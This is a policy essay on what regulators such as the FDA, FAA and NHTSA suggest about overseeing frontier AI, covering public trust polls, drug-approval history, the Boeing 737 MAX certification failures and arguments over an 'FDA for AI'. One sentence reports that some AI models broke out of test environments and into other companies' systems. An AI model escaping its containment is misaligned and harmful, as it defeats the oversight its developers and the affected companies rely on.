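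Respondents trusted doctors (3.09) and scientists (2.99) more than the FDA, and trusted drug companies (2.57), the president's office (2.29) and Congress (2.10) less. Trust in the FDA averaged 3.16 among liberals and 2.53 among conservatives. Women, rural residents and people unhappy with their own health care also trusted the agency less, even after the researchers accounted for other differences. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the differences between groups are probably more reliable than the averages.

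Once the researchers accounted for trust in other institutions, people's opinion of the president's office had no clear connection with their trust in the FDA. That may have changed since. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the share of Americans with confidence in the FDA fell from 73% to 63% in Annenberg's surveys, and the center's director attributed the decline in confidence in health agencies to Democrats and people who lean Democratic (The Washington Times, 2025). By August 2026, confidence in the FDA and two other health agencies was between 59% and 61%, compared with 87% for people's own doctors or other primary care providers (Medical Economics, 2026). In YouGov's February survey, Republicans trusted the FDA slightly more than Democrats did, the opposite of what the 2022 survey would suggest.

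Measured trust depends heavily on the question. In September 2024, the month of Annenberg's 73%, only 34% of Americans rated the FDA positively in a Gallup poll (2024). Annenberg asks about confidence, whereas Gallup asks whether an agency is doing an "excellent, good, only fair or poor job" and counts only the first two answers as positive. Somebody who thinks the FDA does an "only fair" job might still trust what it says about a drug. People who disagree about whether the public trusts a regulator can therefore usually both cite a reputable poll, so it is safer to compare agencies within one poll than across several.

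### Labels and new names

Some people trust the FDA without knowing what it is. In interviews for *Women's Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products*, one woman said, "Do I know what the FDA is? No. But I trust it." Her reason was that she had seen the name all her life, on food and in medical facilities.

Alon-Barkat and Gilad (2017), in *Compensating For Poor Performance With Promotional Symbols*, used a survey experiment to test whether symbols can offset poor performance. In such an experiment, researchers randomly decide which respondents see the symbols, so a difference in opinion between the groups is very likely due to the symbols. Their evidence suggests that symbols can partly make up for an organization's poor performance. *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* found in experiments with American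 adults that how an agency communicated about a crisis also affected what people thought.

A symbol presumably works by reminding people of something they already feel, so these results may not support renaming an unpopular agency. The woman in the interviews had heard the FDA's name for decades. The government's AI testing center is on its third name in about three years, so the public has had very little time to attach any feeling to the first two. Another new name would probably make little difference to most citizens, although AI scientists and companies might read the loss of the word "safety" as a sign of what the center's leaders want.

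The experiment also supports the worry that an agency can gain more from looking careful than from being careful. Son found that citizens have trouble judging much besides expertise, so they couldn't easily tell the difference.

### Who should check AI?

Polls about AI tend to offer "the government" as a single choice. In a spring 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, Gallup asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety. Of the respondents, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government, and 37% chose the companies themselves. Respondents could choose more than one kind of tester, and many evidently did.

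The wording probably raised support for the experts, since "independent" is a flattering word. The question also didn't specify who would choose the experts, pay them or give them access to the models, so a private verifier with a government license could qualify, and perhaps so could a NIST scientist protected from dismissal. The poll is better evidence against letting companies test themselves unsupervised than for any particular agency.

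The same survey asked who should write the rules. About 54% wanted the government to do it, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. A self-regulatory organization under a government agency could in principle satisfy both of the larger groups. But Gallup didn't describe such an organization to respondents, and people might like it less if they knew that the companies would help to run it.

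Many Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In early 2025, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% did while 47% did not. The second question was worded differently and came after a change of president, so the two results don't establish that trust rose.

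Few surveys distinguish between parts of the government. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did so in 2018, when they asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each with the confidence of about half the public. This is weak evidence that the public would trust a security agency to oversee AI, because the question was about building AI and the Defense Department's ratings have since fallen to a record low.

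A tester mainly produces information, and Americans are losing trust in government information as well. The share who have "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in what federal agencies tell them about the government fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). In early 2026, YouGov found that 67% of Republicans trusted federal data about the economy. Only 22% of Democrats did, down from 54% a year earlier. If people treat AI test results the same way, a government finding that a model is safe would mainly reassure the president's supporters.

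Even an agency that people trust may lose their support when it requires them to give something up. *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* starts from the theory that agencies earn legitimacy by convincing people of their expertise. This is plausible, but most polls don't ask respondents to give anything up. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A Politico poll in March 2026 found that Americans preferred stricter testing of new drugs to faster access, as the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills noted. Both questions describe a delay that affects nobody in particular, and a patient waiting for one of those drugs might well answer differently.

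A better experiment would tell people that the government had blocked an AI model they use at work. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read that the decision came from NIST, the NSA, the Commerce Department or a new independent agency, give everyone the same reasons for it, and ask whether they accepted it. If the answers hardly varied by agency, Congress could choose an agency on grounds other than its popularity.

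## Case history: the FDA

The FDA tells companies that they can't sell a product and patients that they can't have it, the kind of decision an AI overseer might have to make. Yet in the 1960s and 1970s it was one of the most admired public agencies in the world. That record helps explain why people who want strict AI regulation often ask for an "FDA for AI." But the agency began with no power to refuse a drug. The food and drug law of 1906 let officials act only against mislabeled or adulterated products that were already on sale, and the small office that enforced it stayed inside the Agriculture Department until 1940.

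### Two disasters and two laws

In the fall of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture for safety, because no law required it. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had labeled it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists worked to trace the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

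The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA and its allies did much to bring this about, and that it was not simply a reaction to the deaths. FDA officials had wanted the power for some time. According to a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, newspapers at first paid little attention to the victims, who were mostly black men. Then a report that the Agriculture Department helped write described the death of a young white girl. Women's groups and sympathetic members of Congress helped the FDA use the resulting anger to get the law passed.

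Under the 1938 Act, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The FDA had won over Congress and the women's groups, partly by recovering the poison quickly (a performative success) and partly by taking the side of the victims' families (a moral one). Its technical reputation probably mattered less then, since identifying the poison took no unusual skill.

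Skill mattered much more in the thalidomide case. In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety evidence weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the sixty-day review period each time. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

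Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, was meanwhile struggling to pass a drug bill that the FDA had helped draft. In July his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which called her a heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The story won the FDA support from the press and the general public. It strengthened both the agency's technical and moral reputations, because Kelsey had used her expertise to protect children.

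The thalidomide story is weaker evidence of the FDA's judgment than it seemed, though, because an agency that stalled every application would also have stopped the drug. The new law was also an odd response to the disaster. Its most important addition required companies to prove their drugs worked, but Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the existing safety rules.

### How the FDA's trials became the world's

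The 1962 law also ended approval by default, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. It gave the agency authority over clinical research, which officials used in 1963 to set out three phases of testing. In phase 1, researchers usually give a drug to a few healthy volunteers to see whether it is toxic. In phases 2 and 3, they give it to people with the disease, first a small group and then a much larger one, to learn whether it works and what harm it does.

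Most of this originated outside the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell credit cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, with much of the thinking behind phased trials, and parts of the drug industry had already begun to adopt randomized trials. But the FDA's veto made the good practice of a few laboratories normal everywhere. Companies built departments to deal with the agency. Judges deferred to it, and it won a string of court cases. By the 1970s it had a strong technical reputation among scientists and, at least in the courts, a strong procedural one.

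Companies feared the FDA, partly because they couldn't always tell what it wanted. Asterisk retells Carpenter's story of Genentech, a young biotech company that in 1982 failed to ask whether the FDA would accept the outcomes its trial measured. The agency rejected the product, which stunned the company. FDA staff now routinely meet companies beforehand to explain what evidence they expect.

Foreign regulators were another audience. European countries long had easier approval standards and let companies summarize trial data instead of reporting it fully. Europe later moved toward the American standard rather than loosening its rules to compete for industry, and Carpenter and Ezell report that many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. This is some reassurance that strict American rules for AI wouldn't only drive standards down elsewhere. But drug companies put up with the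 FDA because they want American customers, and a foreign army building AI for its own use doesn't have that incentive.

### Attacks from both sides

Through the 1970s, most complaints about delay came from drug companies and economists, who pointed out that new drugs often reached Europeans first, a gap known as the "drug lag." The FDA withstood them fairly easily. In the 1980s people dying of AIDS and cancer made a similar complaint, and in October 1988 about a thousand AIDS protesters gathered outside FDA headquarters. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, considers these threats to the agency's moral reputation "far more powerful than drug lag criticism."

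Officials gave patients without alternatives access to experimental drugs. They also required fewer trials for some drugs and relied more on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumor shrinkage, used in place of outcomes patients care about, such as living longer. Carpenter sees this as a skillful adjustment that kept the FDA in control. He may be right about the 1980s, but the shortcuts also gave later officials more room to approve drugs on thin evidence.

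The fees that companies began paying the FDA in 1992 improved its results but made its motives more suspect. Its staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and it became the fastest drug reviewer in the world. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the agency must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them leverage over the people who review their products. This suspicion made the 2004 withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx more damaging, because the FDA had been slow to act on the evidence against the drug. The share of Americans who said the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

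In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, based on a surrogate endpoint: the drug cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Only one of its two large trials suggested that it slowed patients' decline, and none of the eleven outside experts who voted at an FDA advisory meeting had found the evidence of benefit sufficient. Three members of the advisory committee resigned after the approval, and congressional investigators later criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen. Medicare then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, few patients took it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling it. Patients' groups had pressed for approval on moral grounds, much as AIDS activists had, but this time the FDA lost some of its technical reputation among scientists by granting it.

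### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Conflict over COVID vaccines had already turned many Americans against the FDA when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025. Kennedy, who oversees the agency, has repeatedly called it corrupt, according to Tian's *Trust in the FDA is collapsing* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's scientists recommended tighter oversight of peptide therapies while Kennedy pushed for looser rules. The FDA also abruptly changed its position on Moderna's flu vaccine application. Tian argues that such reversals unsettle the whole industry because companies can no longer rely on what officials told them earlier. Newsday's commentary *FDA turmoil* (2026) accuses the administration of tying certain drug approvals to political considerations.

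The FDA lost an estimated 15% of its employees in the staff cuts of 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also has no permanent commissioner. Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and the White House withdrew the nomination of Heidi Overton in November because few senators supported her. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, then resigned effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Kennedy replaced him with Sara Brenner, who had been acting commissioner in early 2025. Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

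### How fast can an agency lose its reputation?

The FDA took about 25 years, from 1937 to 1962, to become an admired gatekeeper. Polls give a rough idea of how quickly public trust can fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks people whether they are confident that health agencies provide trustworthy information. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, measures trust in the health recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which, like the FDA, answers to Kennedy.

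| Poll question | Earlier | Later | Points lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA does a good or excellent job on drugs | 61% (2000) | 36% (2006) | 4 |
| Confidence in the FDA (Annenberg) | 74% (Feb. 2024) | 62% (Feb. 2026) | 6 |
| Confidence in the National Institutes of Health (Annenberg) | 75% (Feb. 2024) | 62% (Feb. 2026) | 6.5 |
| Confidence in the CDC (Annenberg) | 76% (Feb. 2024) | 60% (Feb. 2026) | 8 |
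| Trust in CDC recommendations (Harvard) | 77% (spring 2025) | 50% (spring 2026) | 27 |

Question wording makes a large difference here too, since Annenberg found that confidence in the CDC fell only 7 points over roughly the year in which the Harvard poll found a fall of 27. Tian writes that trust in the FDA has gone from about three-quarters to half in two years, but this may compare different polls. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) did put trust in the FDA at 53%, but Annenberg's own figures show a serious loss rather than a collapse, with only about one in six people who had confidence in the agency in early 2024 having lost it two years later.

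The table also suggests that the FDA lost public confidence because of a change of leaders, which the National Institutes of Health went through too. Asterisk's reviewer instead blames a collapse of trust in institutions throughout society, and others blame the FDA's own mistakes. But Annenberg found that confidence held steady through 2024 and fell in 2025, and that the NIH, which mainly funds research and approves no drugs, lost as much confidence as the FDA. In February 2026, the public also had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists (67%) than in their leaders (43%). An AI testing office inside a department could likewise lose public trust because of a secretary its scientists did not choose.

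Some of this loss could reverse under another president. KFF found that between 2023 and 2025, trust in the FDA's vaccine information fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats while rising among Republicans. The lost staff may be harder to replace, since experienced reviewers take years to train. The FDA's influence over methods should last longest, because scientists in other countries will keep running phased trials whoever leads the agency. So public confidence and the agency's expertise can suffer badly within a year or two, even after decades of good work, but the standards it has set are much more durable.

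### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether a system like the FDA's could work for frontier AI. Their answer depends on several conditions that drug regulators can mostly assume.

Drug regulators have an identifiable product, the molecule, and researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same one. In 2024 there was no clear way to define which AI models were risky enough to need approval, and customers could modify a model after approval. A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it, because a thief can copy it, whereas a failed drug is usually harmless on the shelf. The NSA director can now designate a "covered frontier model," which gives officials a way to decide which models to examine, but the product still changes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that when Anthropic's Fable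 returned after the export restrictions of June 2026, it had new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models.

Regulators also need to know which firms to watch. The main developers were well known in 2024, but the government knew far less about how they worked than it knows about banks or drug companies. Many other businesses build products on the developers' models, and some developers let anyone download a model and run it privately. Several of the biggest American companies now have testing agreements with the government and a deadline to hire outside auditors, which makes them easier to watch but does little about downloaded models.

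The tests have to measure known harms. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what usually follows from it, and a large trial can show how often a drug causes it. In 2024 nobody knew how to put reliable probabilities on the worst harms from AI, and there might be harms nobody had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke bad behavior from a model to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators now have real incidents to study, including models that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but a few incidents provide far less evidence than a large clinical trial. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government estimate the costs of the most severe AI risks in advance, as it already requires insurers to do for hypothetical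 terrorist attacks. This could help officials decide how much caution is justified, though estimates of how likely such a disaster is would still depend heavily on judgment.

Finally, a regulator has to see both the testing and the development. Drug companies register their trials with the FDA, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in them. Even so, companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. In 2024, AI developers could do most of their testing in private. A Biden executive order required them to report some results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the early access that developers now give the government is voluntary. Development is somewhat easier to detect, because training a frontier model takes huge data centers, but American officials have little power over a model built abroad.

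Carpenter and Ezell say the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing strict testing and limits on release, and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Definitions of the risks have improved somewhat since 2024, but enforcement has progressed very little while testing remains voluntary.

The FDA's history makes these conditions less discouraging. In 1937 Massengill had done no tests and didn't have to report its testing to officials. Registered trials and compliance departments came largely after Congress gave the agency more power. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly prepare the way. Their main worry about this gradual route is that an AI catastrophe might come first and be hard to recover from. Congress was able to learn from the sulfanilamide deaths, terrible as they were.

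### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to senators an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. The Cato Institute opposes this kind of review, arguing that a government office with the power to hold back models would probably fall under the influence of industry, create legal uncertainty and punish companies that politicians dislike. It considers retaliation a particular danger for AI because models can produce speech. The FDA's recent troubles give this argument some support. If a health secretary can put this much pressure on scientists at a long-established agency, a new AI regulator with no reputation would be easier to pressure.

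But Cato also argues that the informal review the White House used in 2026 is in some ways worse than a formal system. An agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the June restrictions lifted. Cato also warns that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is poor evidence for this, because by Cato's own account the company said it had helped officials test the model and had been assured by them that the model was safe. The case does more to show that companies couldn't predict what the government would do. Cato wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and clearly limits the regulator's power. Many supporters of regulation could accept that, though they would disagree about whether the regulator should have a veto.

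The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It is more interested in how the FDA's veto produces information. Drug companies once had little reason to find out how their products worked, and the need for approval gave them one. Fines do this less well, since a rich technology company can treat them as a cost of doing business. AI Now also wants developers to show what good their products do, as drug companies have had to since 1962, because a regulator can't weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured.

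AI Now thinks this approach suits particular uses of AI better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumors, but it can't list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. For those models, AI Now suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. This limits how far its argument supports an FDA for frontier AI, because some of the gravest dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, come from the general-purpose models.

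Drug regulation also relies on people outside the FDA. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug that the agency should not have approved, and insurers can decline to pay for it, as Medicare largely did with Aduhelm. AI Now considers these outside checks important and finds that they are still immature for AI. Millions of people can start using a new AI model on the day a company releases it, without needing approval from anyone comparable to a doctor or an insurer. An AI regulator's mistakes would therefore do more damage than the FDA's unless insurers and large business customers began to demand safety evidence themselves.

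## Case histories: the FAA and NHTSA

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA's staff review the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the reviewing. Automakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve new cars, but looks for defects once people are driving them. The FAA and NHTSA both belong to the Transportation Department, and both have had to deal with software that takes control from a human operator, which the FDA rarely does.

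### The world's model certifier

A new airliner design needs a type certificate, and each plane that leaves the factory needs an airworthiness certificate. For decades, regulators in other countries accepted the FAA's type certificates after a fairly brief review of their own, because they trusted its engineers and didn't want to repeat years of work. This gave the FAA a lot of influence abroad, but it also meant that an FAA mistake could spread around the world.

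The law that created the FAA in 1958 required it both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Officials assured the public that the airline was safe, although FAA staff had been worried about it for months. The agency grounded the airline a month after the crash. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority.

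The change was smaller than it sounded, since the law still requires the administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Even after it, many employees of the FAA's safety organization thought that its senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals, according to a draft internal survey from February 2020 cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). About half of the respondents didn't expect anyone to address safety concerns, and 34% said that fear of retribution kept some employees from reporting them.

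### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA delegates some checks to manufacturers' own employees. It used to appoint individual engineers at each company, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Since 2009, Boeing has had a broader arrangement, an Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company selects and manages the people who represent the government. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company.

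At the start of a project, Boeing and the FAA agree on which rules apply to the new plane and what evidence Boeing will provide for each one. The FAA decides which items to review itself. For the others, a Boeing employee called an authorized representative studies the evidence and certifies for the FAA that it satisfies the rule. FAA staff mostly supervise these representatives instead of repeating their work. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees.

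The representatives act for the FAA but depend on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey is more persuasive than most evidence of this kind because Boeing ran it for its own use, and the House committee obtained it from a whistleblower.

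### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX was an update of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

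Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the total could have approached $400 million.

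The table follows the committee's account of what Boeing's staff knew and what reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a response within 4 seconds |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification work and training; an authorized representative agrees | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
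| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the plane's tail surface further at low speed | Officials agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative doesn't pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors doesn't work on most MAX planes, and plans to fix it in 2020 | The FAA doesn't find out until after the first crash |

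The redesign let MCAS move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, up from 0.6. Boeing did not reassess what would happen if the more powerful version failed. The FAA at first retained the safety assessment that covered MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Offices within the FAA also failed to share what they knew, so the people deciding on pilot training understood MCAS differently from the people reviewing flight controls.

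At least four authorized representatives knew about the 2012 simulator result, and the committee found no sign that any of them reported it. If each had independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, the FAA would have had a 94% chance of hearing about it. Their silence therefore probably had a common cause. It may have been pressure from Boeing, but the committee acknowledges that the rules also didn't require Boeing to disclose the result, so better people in the same jobs might not have reported it either.

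The comparison with AI is fairly close. A developer could add a powerful capability to an existing model and describe the change as a minor update. If the overseer reviews only what the developer calls new, it may never examine that capability.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

On October 29, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew on the plane's previous flight had survived the same malfunction because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches to use.

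The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency was relying on Boeing to finish the new software before another crash.

The FAA took a risk by letting the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. On March 10, 2019, the same chain of events brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two flights to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, followed by the European Union and Canada. The FAA grounded it on March 13, saying that new data had linked the two crashes.

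A later inspector general's report, which HSToday summarized, found that the FAA's actions after the crashes were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, so the process was probably part of the problem. Waiting for data is reasonable when a needless grounding does about as much harm as a crash, but here another crash would have been far worse than a few weeks of canceled flights. The FAA's officials had also certified the plane, so grounding it would have cast doubt on their own decision. Chinese officials had less reputation at stake in the FAA's certificate, and China's trade dispute with the United States may have made them quicker to act.

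The delay damaged the FAA's standing abroad. The agency cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but European and Canadian regulators, who had trusted the FAA's technical judgment for decades, ran their own reviews and took about two months longer. They also let pilots silence a distracting alarm, which the FAA had not done.

### Capture or concealment?

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture." The best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, including over lightning protection on another plane, the 787. If the experts were right, those decisions come fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because Boeing sought a weaker safety decision and got it.

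Both parties criticized Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, might have been biased against a big manufacturer and a Republican administration's FAA, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. Its staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, and that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

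Capture explains the handling of MCAS less well, because officials can't do a company a favor by ignoring a danger they don't know about. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Congress also shares the responsibility, because a law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash pushed the FAA to delegate more work, as manufacturers had wanted. Even FAA officials who were completely loyal to the public would have had trouble taking work back from Boeing.

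### Reform, and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress reversed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, the FAA must approve the people a company chooses as its representatives, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move a plane's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new critical feature. If this law had been in force ten years earlier, Boeing would have found it much harder to play down MCAS.

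In February 2021, after the law had passed, the inspector general made 14 recommendations and concluded that "much work remains," Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Rep. Peter DeFazio, the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), promised to press the FAA to carry out the Act without delay.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month and later sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025). The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to sign off on a plane that the representative thought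 didn't meet the standards. Congress had outlawed that kind of pressure three years earlier.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, but also the FAA's ineffective inspections. The inspector general had separately found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to find and fix production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

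But the panel failure is poor evidence against delegation. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so a government inspector had cleared the Alaska Airlines plane. A final inspection couldn't easily reveal missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, whoever carried it out.

The FAA has since returned this part of Boeing's authority. Starting in late September 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with government inspectors. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On July 17, 2026, it announced that the two groups had made comparable findings over eight months and that Boeing could issue all the certificates from the following Monday. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the monthly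 production limit has risen to 47.

Alternating weeks made for a better test than most regulators run, because the same factory produced both sets of planes under nearly the same conditions. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their findings with its own, which gave them more reason to be careful than they will have now. Another limitation is that the test concerned finished planes, while the worst failure, MCAS, was in the design.

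The FAA has kept closer control over designs. It certified the smaller MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and assumptions about pilots. The larger MAX 10 followed on October 20. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that it had undergone thousands of hours of test flights. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reported that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for MAX planes already in service. Airlines have three years from the approval to install the improvements, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*.

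The FAA's current head, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson (2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*) that the goal was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process," not to soften the rules. Collaboration could mean that Boeing tells the FAA about problems sooner or that the FAA objects less often, and it will take years to find out which.

### The case for delegation

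The strongest practical argument for delegation is that no agency could staff every check. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. He may have exaggerated to defend his agency, but even a quarter of that would have been hard to get from Congress. The FAA would also have had to hire many of the new employees from the manufacturers, since few others know how to design an airliner.

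The safety record is also very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. European regulators also let approved manufacturers do much of their own checking, and Europe's airlines are about as safe. Flying has become one of the safest ways to travel under this method, so it would be strange to call the method a failure.

However, the record doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. Pilot training, air traffic control, better engines and thorough crash investigations have all made flying safer. Much of the improvement also came under the older system, in which the FAA appointed its representatives individually. The record is best read as evidence that a regulator can safely delegate routine checks on well-understood technology. MCAS was new, and the FAA delegated its review partly because nobody had told the agency how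 new it was.

Most of frontier AI is new in this sense. AI testing has no equivalent of the thousands of settled engineering questions that an authorized representative can answer from a handbook, so a government could probably safely delegate a smaller share of the checks. But the staff shortage is much worse in AI, so an AI overseer might have to delegate more than the FAA does, with less reason to think it safe.

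### NHTSA's retreat from rules to recalls

NHTSA began with much greater ambitions. Congress passed its founding law unanimously in 1966, hoping that a federal agency would force automakers to develop safety technology they would not have produced on their own. The agency was supposed to do this mainly by setting rules for all new cars. Mashaw and Harfst explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the power to make companies recall defective cars was almost an afterthought. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up on new rules and relied mostly on recalls.

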